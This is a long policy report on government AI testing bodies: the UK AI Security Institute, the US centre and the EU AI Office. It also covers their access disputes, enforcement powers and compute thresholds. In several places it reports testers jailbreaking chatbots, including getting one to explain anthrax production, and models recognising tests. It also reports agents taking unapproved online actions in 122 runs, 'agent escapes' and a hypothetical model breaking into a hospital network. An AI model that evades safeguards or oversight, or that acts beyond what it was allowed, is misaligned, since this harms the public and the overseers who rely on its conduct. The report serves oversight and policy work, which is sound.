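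Some employees call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay. The institute has also had three directors in 14 months, which is a lot for a body whose access depends partly on personal trust. Oliver Ilott was director in July 2025, when other countries' institutes elected him to chair their network (THE AI, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*). By December the director was Adam Beaumont, who had joined only a few months earlier (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Henry de Zoete had the job by September 2026.

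### How a pre-release test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first reaches an agreement with a company, which then gives it a model before release. DSIT reports such agreements with the major frontier developers, and AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Although government institutes get deeper access than most evaluators, AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train their models, The Star reports.

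The institute's specialists try to make the model give answers it should refuse, and measure what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards. They also study whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. The Star describes a session in which four experts got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, although it had refused at first. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The institute reports such faults to the company, which tries to repair them and replies. It publishes some of its findings and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies.

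In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their report, an early published example of such testing, covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

| Part of the test | Who controls it | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | The company | The institute has to wait for the public version |
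| A copy without safety filters | The company | The institute must defeat the filters before it can measure what lies behind them |
| Time | Mainly the company, which sets the release date | Some results arrive after the public has the model |
| Choice of tests | The institute | The company can't choose the questions, but limited access rules some of them out |
| Repairs | The company | The institute can warn ministers but can't delay the release |
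| Tests of openly available models | The institute | It needs no consent |

Even a thorough series of such tests is an evaluation of the model and not an audit of the company.

### Seventeen days without promised access

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a report by Politico. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models.

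Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the September move as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so access had not stopped altogether. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request, but the government played down its importance, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

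The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

Seventeen days is long enough for a company to release a model, and the reversal did not give Britain a right of access to the next one. The institute had spent three years earning the companies' trust, but their home government could still override it with a request. A law compelling access, which the European Union has tried, would strengthen Britain's position, although a company might then have to choose between a British order and an American one.

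### The 32-step attack

In one of the institute's hardest tests, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability, succeeded in three of ten attempts. In May a later version succeeded in six of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. Splitting the nine successes at random between the two sets of ten attempts would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the improvement is likely but unproven.

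One success is enough to show that the model can finish the attack at all. This may matter more to a minister than the exact success rate, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out.

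The number of steps also explains why such results can change suddenly. Suppose each step is equally hard and the model must complete every one:

chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)^32

A model that completes 90% of steps would finish only 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30%, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. Real steps aren't equally hard, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability per step can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, with little warning for an official who sees only completed attacks.

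Anthropic had already told the public that Mythos was dangerous. AISI's testing added a measurement from a body with no model to sell, on a test it also gave to OpenAI's models. Companies' own documents mostly describe their own models, often on tests they selected. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

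The institute has also measured how long such abilities remain exclusive to closed models, which a company's report on its own model wouldn't cover. On cyber tasks, two leading open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, a minister who learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model has roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

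AISI warned in a July briefing that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model may fail because the tester stopped paying for computing before the model had finished. An official should therefore ask how much computing the tester allowed, and what happened when the tester allowed more.

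### 122 runs with unsanctioned actions

In July 2026 the institute also reported 122 runs in which AI agents took online actions that nobody had approved. Governments knew about the attack on Hugging Face, which took place the same month, because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it, but the institute could tell ministers about the 122 runs without waiting for a company to disclose them.

The behaviour appeared in 122 runs, so it was more than a single accident, but that count isn't a rate. It would be about one in eight if the institute had examined 1,000 runs, and about one in 800 if it had examined 100,000. A tally could also count an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a server equally, though the second is far more serious. A minister given such a figure should ask for the total number of runs and for descriptions of the worst case and a typical one.

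The institute's advice to ministers goes beyond single results. In November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) gave the prime minister their view of where AI was heading in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They thought its abilities could outrun people's capacity to control it but were highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Tests such as 122 runs or a simulated network can inform these judgements but not prove them. Without the institute, a prime minister with no technical staff would have had to get them from the companies or their critics.

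### The American counterpart

The United States founded a similar institute soon after Britain did. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after their release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned in early 2025 after the change of president. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an AP report carried by WSOC-TV. The centre's $10 million a year would pay for 50 people at $200,000 each and leave nothing for computing.

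Yet the American government delayed tests by the better funded UK institute with a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are American and have reason to fear export controls and lost contracts, so Washington has influence over them that doesn't come from a testing budget. A larger institute helps a government better judge the models it sees, but access to those models depends more on where the companies are based and what the government could do to them.

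### Whether testers go easy on the companies

An institute that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to be gentle about the last one. Without lying, it could keep a bad result private, choose milder words or stop testing in an area that annoyed the company.

The institute is usually described as finding faults that companies then fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Narayan told Parliament in March that its testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The Star that companies strengthen their systems with the institute's help. The Star also reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

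This is good evidence that the tests are useful, but weaker evidence that the institute is independent. A company benefits when skilled testers find faults privately and for free, so it would welcome them even if they softened their published findings. Findings that publicly embarrass a company are better evidence of independence. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated that testers could routinely get round safeguards built into the model, and Anthropic continued to provide models afterwards. The institute also let a newspaper report that it had broken ChatGPT's safeguards in six hours, although the name of the chatbot that explained how to make anthrax was kept secret for safety reasons.

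The institute has also shown signs of caution. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, de Zoete acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee but also stressed the institute's "trusted relationships" and the models it could still test. The letter was accurate, and diplomacy may have helped restore access, but it was a mild response from the head of a public body that could not do part of its job.

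Parliament could check whether published reports soften the private ones. Each year, a few members with security clearance could read a sample of the private reports and state whether the published versions omitted anything important without a good reason. They would not need engineers, because the private reports would already explain the faults. But Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his parliamentary committee's request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

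Critics also point to harms that the tests didn't prevent. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that pre-release testing had not stopped xAI's model Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the government should review its voluntary approach. This example is little evidence of softened findings, since the institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation. It does show that a government with one of the best testing bodies in the world can still miss harms outside that body's focus.

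### What a smaller state can copy

Few countries can spend £60 million a year on a testing body, and those that can may not get early access to models. Institutes now exist in ten other countries, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They generally evaluate models, conduct research and exchange information but have no direct regulatory power, as All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* explains. A small state can get some of the benefit from their work and concentrate its own staff on questions the institutes are unlikely to answer.

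AISI gives away Inspect, the software it built for running evaluations, and several other national institutes already use it. With Inspect, two or three engineers could test an open-weight model without asking any company. But they would still have to pay for computing, and the institute's warning about cheap tests applies most strongly to poor countries. A ministry that can afford only short runs may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. It would do better to rely on Britain's results for expensive tests, such as those of hacking ability, and spend its own money testing how a model handles the local language, laws and public services.

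Joint tests can help with that. A network of national institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in 2024 with Kenya among its founding members. Its first joint test, led by Britain, the United States and Singapore, used an open model from Meta and showed that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 Singapore led a test of two other openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Such tests need native speakers to write the requests and judge the answers, so a country with few engineers can contribute. Joint tests of open models also continue when a company or a larger government withdraws its cooperation, though they reveal less about the newest closed models.

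A state could also send two or three people to a larger institute for a year. AISI already takes staff on secondment. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australia in 2025 to advise the government, which opened its own centre the following year. Security rules might keep foreign staff away from the most sensitive tests, but those staff could still learn how to design an evaluation and spot a poor one. The ministry should expect companies to try to hire its staff afterwards, and might require anyone it sends to return to government for two years or repay the cost.

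Before buying an AI service, a small state could also ask the supplier to let AISI show it the private report on that model in confidence. If the supplier refused, the state would still know that a report existed and that the supplier would rather delay the sale, or perhaps lose it, than share the report.

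## Compelling disclosure and hiring experts: the European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office gained the legal right to examine AI models on 2 August 2026, a right Britain's institute lacks, but it has fewer specialists than the institute. Until then the Office, like the British institute, relied on companies to give access voluntarily. In May OpenAI offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to one model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

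The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the 2024 AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the act applies to these companies wherever they have their headquarters. Each company must keep technical documents, inform businesses that build on its model, and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", a class the act defines mainly by training compute, must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

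### From first letter to fine

A hypothetical company has €20 billion in yearly revenue. A model it already sells in Europe breaks out of a test and enters a hospital's network.

The AI Office might first hear of a risky model from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and it must give its reasons. The Office may then use its other powers but doesn't have to. It can also act on its own initiative or after a complaint from a business that has built the model into a product, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

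Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents the act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the company has complied. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and the panel can ask the Commission to send a request (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). The Commission writes to the imaginary company to ask for its risk assessment, its incident report and the records of the test.

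If the answer is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, even if the paperwork was adequate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies how much access the company may have to give. Access can range from black-box to white-box and can include the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model and everything the company's own employees can see.

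The same regulation addresses two of the problems that outside evaluators reported in 2025. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity, which makes it harder for a company to substitute a weaker model during a test. It can also order the company to switch off any logging that would record the test questions.

Under Article 93 the Commission can tell the company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the market. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the act, the Commission can keep the model off the market while it is still investigating.

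Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For the imaginary company, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model. It has five years from the offence to do so. Each formal step restarts the five years, but the total normally can't exceed ten.

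| Step | The company's main rights | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To know the legal basis, purpose and deadline; to ask for more time; to answer through lawyers | Which records should exist, and whether any are missing |
| Evaluation | To know what access it must give; to object to an expert, with reasons | Which tests would reveal the fault |
| Measures | To offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding | Whether the proposed repair would work |
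| Preliminary findings | To reply within a period of at least 21 days, in up to 50 pages plus evidence; to have outside lawyers and experts read most of the file | Whether the reply undermines the finding |
| Fine | To appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | Whether the evidence would convince a judge |

A competent lawyer can manage the company's rights at every step. The judgements in the last column mostly require somebody who understands AI models.

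### Staff, panel and contractors

Before the powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures in an answer to the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. Some people may have left, or the two counts may cover different groups.

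Three days later the Commission announced that it would add 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have fewer than 80 people, while the British institute has more than 100 technical staff alone. In September eight think tanks asked for 160 people by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

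The AI Office has hired some strong researchers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, previously at Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, as the first member of the safety unit. But the EU's standard recruitment is slow and poorly suited to the job. In the autumn of 2026 the EU institutions together advertised for 240 AI specialists, with pay starting at €8,911 a month, according to the Greek site insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. Candidates take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice paper on their subject and a writing test. Someone who has never tried to break a model's safeguards could pass all of these.

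The scientific panel adds 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Its members aren't employees of the AI Office, so they can keep their university posts. The Commission can appoint any of them to evaluate a model without another selection procedure, which would save time after an accident. It can also create a standing list of other experts through an open call. The AI Office has separately appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

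The AI Office hires contractors for longer projects. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million, divided into six lots. Five cover specific risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The other covers evaluating AI agents, whose safety and security the European Commission specifically cites as a reason for the tender. The lots average €1.5 million each, about the price of one AAL-2 audit by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, so the contractors can develop tests for the AI Office but can't examine every company.

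The Commission is also building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Its experts could then run a model without depending on the company's computers, but the Commission would also become a target for anyone who wanted to steal the model.

### Experts who also work for the companies

The act requires appointed experts to be independent of every AI provider. The few organisations experienced in testing frontier models often can't meet a strict version of that rule, because they learned by testing for the companies, and several now have agreements to assess OpenAI or Anthropic from the inside.

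The Commission's regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and what contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, should end around March 2027, so the Commission would still have to consider it if it wanted to hire Apollo for an evaluation at the start of 2028. Because the rule covers contracts with any provider, the Commission can't avoid these conflicts by sending Anthropic's evaluators to OpenAI and vice versa.

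However, the regulation only requires the Commission to "take into account" these ties and doesn't automatically exclude anyone. This is probably unavoidable, since a complete ban could leave the Commission with independent experts who had never tested a frontier model. But it leaves officials with a difficult choice about whom to accept. They could reduce the risk by publishing each expert's ties and their reasons for accepting them, and by adding to the team a panel member who has no such ties.

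Companies can object to an expert, which protects them from an evaluator who works for a competitor. An objection can end an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify, so companies can't easily use objections to remove a strict evaluator. The expert must declare any interests, keep the company's secrets and remain independent throughout the appointment. The rules don't impose a waiting period before an expert may work for the company, so the hope of a later contract could still influence the result.

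### The Code of Practice

Companies will remain responsible for most evaluations. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote after consulting companies and others. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act.

The code's safety chapter says that a company should have qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The company doesn't need external evaluators if it can show that the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't find anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

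Both exceptions are sensible in principle. Repeating every test after a minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a company can't hire an evaluator if none is available. But the company makes the first judgement about whether its models are similar, and with only a few hundred full-time evaluators in the world, it may fail to find one even if it searches in good faith. Officials should ask to see the call for evaluators, the applications and the reasons for rejecting each applicant, all of which they can read without an engineer.

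Virkkunen describes external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That goes further than the act's text, which requires evaluations and adversarial testing but doesn't expressly say that outsiders must do them. The express commitment to external testing is in the code, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that thorough internal tests are enough, and the AI Office would need the expertise to answer that argument.

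Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Amazon and IBM also signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta still has to obey the act, but the AI Office can't hold it to the code's commitments.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent the first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right for all of the requests, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

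One set of letters concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq says the second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Other reports give "more than 30" as the total for both sets. The recipients included companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and the Commission at first named none of them. In October it confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

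Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some EU procedures, a company may decline to answer a simple request. For general-purpose models, however, the act allows fines for failing to comply, so a company that declined to answer because of the title would be taking a serious risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before they became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. But the AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews.

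By early November the companies had answered the first round of questions, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

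Virkkunen explained the reason for these questions to ECO and other journalists. Companies must report serious incidents and had done so, she said, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had announced no fines and no model evaluations under Article 92.

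Any case would begin with an argument over whether the act applies. The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI told the METR team that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model not intended for release. But some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts disagree about whether that approach would succeed. President Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

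### Can a threat of fines replace engineers?

Supporters of the European approach can argue that the AI Office doesn't have to know the right answer, because a company risks a large fine if it answers the Office's questions falsely or incompletely. The company already employs people who know the truth, and the law makes it use them. Lawyers' advice shows some sign of this, as Mondaq tells companies to check their replies thoroughly internally before sending them.

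When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. Officials could see from the announcement, without inspecting any code, that Facebook's claim might have been false. The Commission investigated, found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million. But it had already approved the purchase, the approval stood, and the fine was less than 1% of the $19 billion price.

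The threat of a fine deters a company from lying only if it thinks it could be caught. Suppose an honest answer would delay the imaginary company's next model and cost it €100 million. If the maximum fine were €600 million, a company that cared only about money would lie if it thought the chance of being caught and fined in full was below one in six. The Commission can raise that chance without hiring engineers. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and businesses that build on a model can complain. Lawsuits in the United States may also produce documents that contradict what a company has told the Commission.

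None of this helps if the company doesn't know the answer. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR's team left out most of the relevant activity, and nothing suggests that OpenAI knew this at the time. If the AI Office had asked for every transcript showing signs of the attack, it might have received the same incomplete files and not thought to compare them with the agents' message board. The threat of a fine for negligence might make companies search harder, but officials would have to discover that a search had been poor before they could impose one.

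Expertise also matters in court. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for rebates that it said shut out a competitor. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission's economic analysis was incomplete, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. The Commission had far more experience of competition cases than it has of AI, and it still lost after 15 years. An AI company could similarly attack an evaluation by arguing that the testers used too few attempts, the wrong version of the model or an unrealistic task.

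Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the system, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups, in an open letter to EU leaders, argue that the act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing use and test results. They are right that legal power doesn't provide this ability. The Commission can use that power to obtain evidence and bring in an expert to read it, but somebody still has to know what evidence to look for.

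A government that copied Article 91 could put some of that knowledge into the letter. An outside expert could draft a standard request once, and ordinary lawyers could send it to every company. In it, the government would ask which records the company searched, who chose the search terms and which employee can answer further questions. It would also require the company to check its files against a second record of the same events, as METR's team did, and report the result. If the company reported that only 20 of 100 items matched, an official would know to write again.

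## Counting the compute behind a model: the European threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Office can't question a company about a dangerous model without knowing that the model exists, so the AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission of any general-purpose model they train with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, and the company must meet the act's heaviest duties unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception.

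A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 10^25 of them is ten trillion trillion. The threshold is a total, like the distance a car has driven, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that speed, a single A100 would need about 1,000 years to reach the European threshold, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

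### Why regulators count compute

Officials would rather measure danger directly, but they can't test a model before it exists. Developers can estimate their training compute before they start because they reserve chips months in advance. Compute is also a rough guide to ability, since models trained with more of it predict text more accurately, and models that do so tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that a company gains little by cutting its compute to avoid a threshold, because the resulting model will generally be weaker and pose less risk.

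Training with more compute costs more, so a compute threshold exempts most universities and small firms. Sarvam's reported bill implies a price of about ₹138 per chip-hour. At that price, reaching 10^25 operations on the same chips would cost roughly ₹96 crore, or $11 million.

California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's. California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and Illinois both reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. A federal order from 2023 also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

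### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model. For each token of training text, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, according to one of the examples in the European Commission's guidelines for AI companies (2025).

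The Commission offers this formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models instead use a "mixture of experts", which activates only a few groups of parameters for each token. For these models, the auditor should count only the active parameters, because the others add no operations.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved

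The last term is necessary because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, and 40% is a reasonable guess for a large cluster. Invoices and delivery notes don't show this share, so an auditor needs the company's measurements or must try several values.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, to compare the two methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours, which give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. The two results differ by about 16%.

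### What the Commission counts

A company must generally count all computing that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and other training after the main run. It must also count the computing used to generate artificial training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It may leave out tests of the finished model and experiments that only informed its researchers.

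A company may choose how to estimate its compute, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25. Officials should look closely at any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 and ask for the assumptions behind it, which the Commission expects companies to write down.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, and it may learn this before training begins. If it expects to stay below 10^25, it should keep monitoring its compute use in case its estimate was too low. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

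These duties rarely apply to a government agency that adapts somebody else's model. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the adapter generally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. An agency that trained Sarvam's largest released model on another billion tokens of official documents would use about one four-thousandth of that threshold.

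### Sarvam's cluster and Sarvam's models

India allocated 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips to Sarvam for six months, according to TICE News, and this allocation shows how far apart the two counts can be. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds.

The company later released two mixture-of-experts models. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives the number of training tokens for both and the number of active parameters for the smaller one. The larger model has 10.3 billion active parameters, according to its documentation (Sarvam AI, *Sarvam-105B*).

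| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cluster | 4,096 chips × 15.8 million seconds × 10^15 × 40% | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Sarvam 30B | 6 × 2.4 billion active parameters × 16 trillion tokens | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Sarvam 105B | 6 × 10.3 billion active parameters × 12 trillion tokens | 7.4 × 10^23 |
| Both models | Sum of the two | 9.7 × 10^23 |

The cluster could have performed about 27 times the operations needed for the main training of both models. At 40% of peak speed, it could have finished that training in a week. Sarvam's larger model seems to be a factor of 13 below the European threshold, but an auditor who looked only at the cluster might conclude that the company had passed it. Both models are above 10^23 training operations, the level at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose.

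The auditor could also get a misleading total by counting all 105 billion of the larger model's parameters instead of only the active ones. This raises the total to 7.6 × 10^24 operations, close to the 10^25 threshold. Anyone can download the model, so an engineer can check its size. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) also puts the active parameters at about 10 billion. The number of training tokens is harder to check because only Sarvam has the records.

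The gap could have several ordinary explanations. Sarvam says it compared several mixtures of training data, made a lot of artificial data and used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes early clusters that were unreliable during month-long runs and chips that often waited for data. NVIDIA has a reason to stress these problems, because it sold Sarvam the solution. Elsewhere, NVIDIA mentions a third model, with 3 billion parameters, that Sarvam also trained from scratch.

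The plan may have changed too. In May 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced a model with 120 billion parameters. If it had been a dense model trained on 12 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or two months of the cluster's time, but a mixture of experts of the same size needs far less.

| Possible use of the chips | Does it count towards a model's European total? | What the auditor should ask for |
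|---|---|---|
| None, because chips arrived late, broke down or waited for data | No | Installation dates, fault reports and power bills |
| Failed runs whose results the company discarded | Probably not | The cluster's log of jobs |
| Experiments to choose a training method | No, if researchers only learned from them | The purpose and length of each experiment |
| Making private artificial data | Yes, including rejected data | A list of data sets and how the company made them |
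| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | The log for each stage of training |
| Training other models | Yes, towards those models | A list of every model the company has stored |
| Testing models or serving customers | No | Test reports and customer bills |

Nothing public suggests that Sarvam trained a secret model. But an auditor can't rule one out from the published figures, because a training run above 10^25 operations would fit inside the gap. It would have needed the whole cluster for about 71 days at 40% of peak speed.

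This also means the auditor doesn't have to account for every hour. The released models account for about seven of the 182 days. If records account for another 106, fewer than 70 remain, which is too little time to train a hidden model above the threshold. The auditor should ask about number formats before relying on the 70-day limit. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, so a hidden model trained in that format might need only 35 days.

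Officials can also do this arithmetic before a model exists. Sarvam plans to train a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Financial Express' *Sarvam plans trillion-parameter AI model in 6 months*. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar* (2026) that training should take three to four months once the cluster is ready. If each chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of it, training will use between 7 × 10^25 and 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

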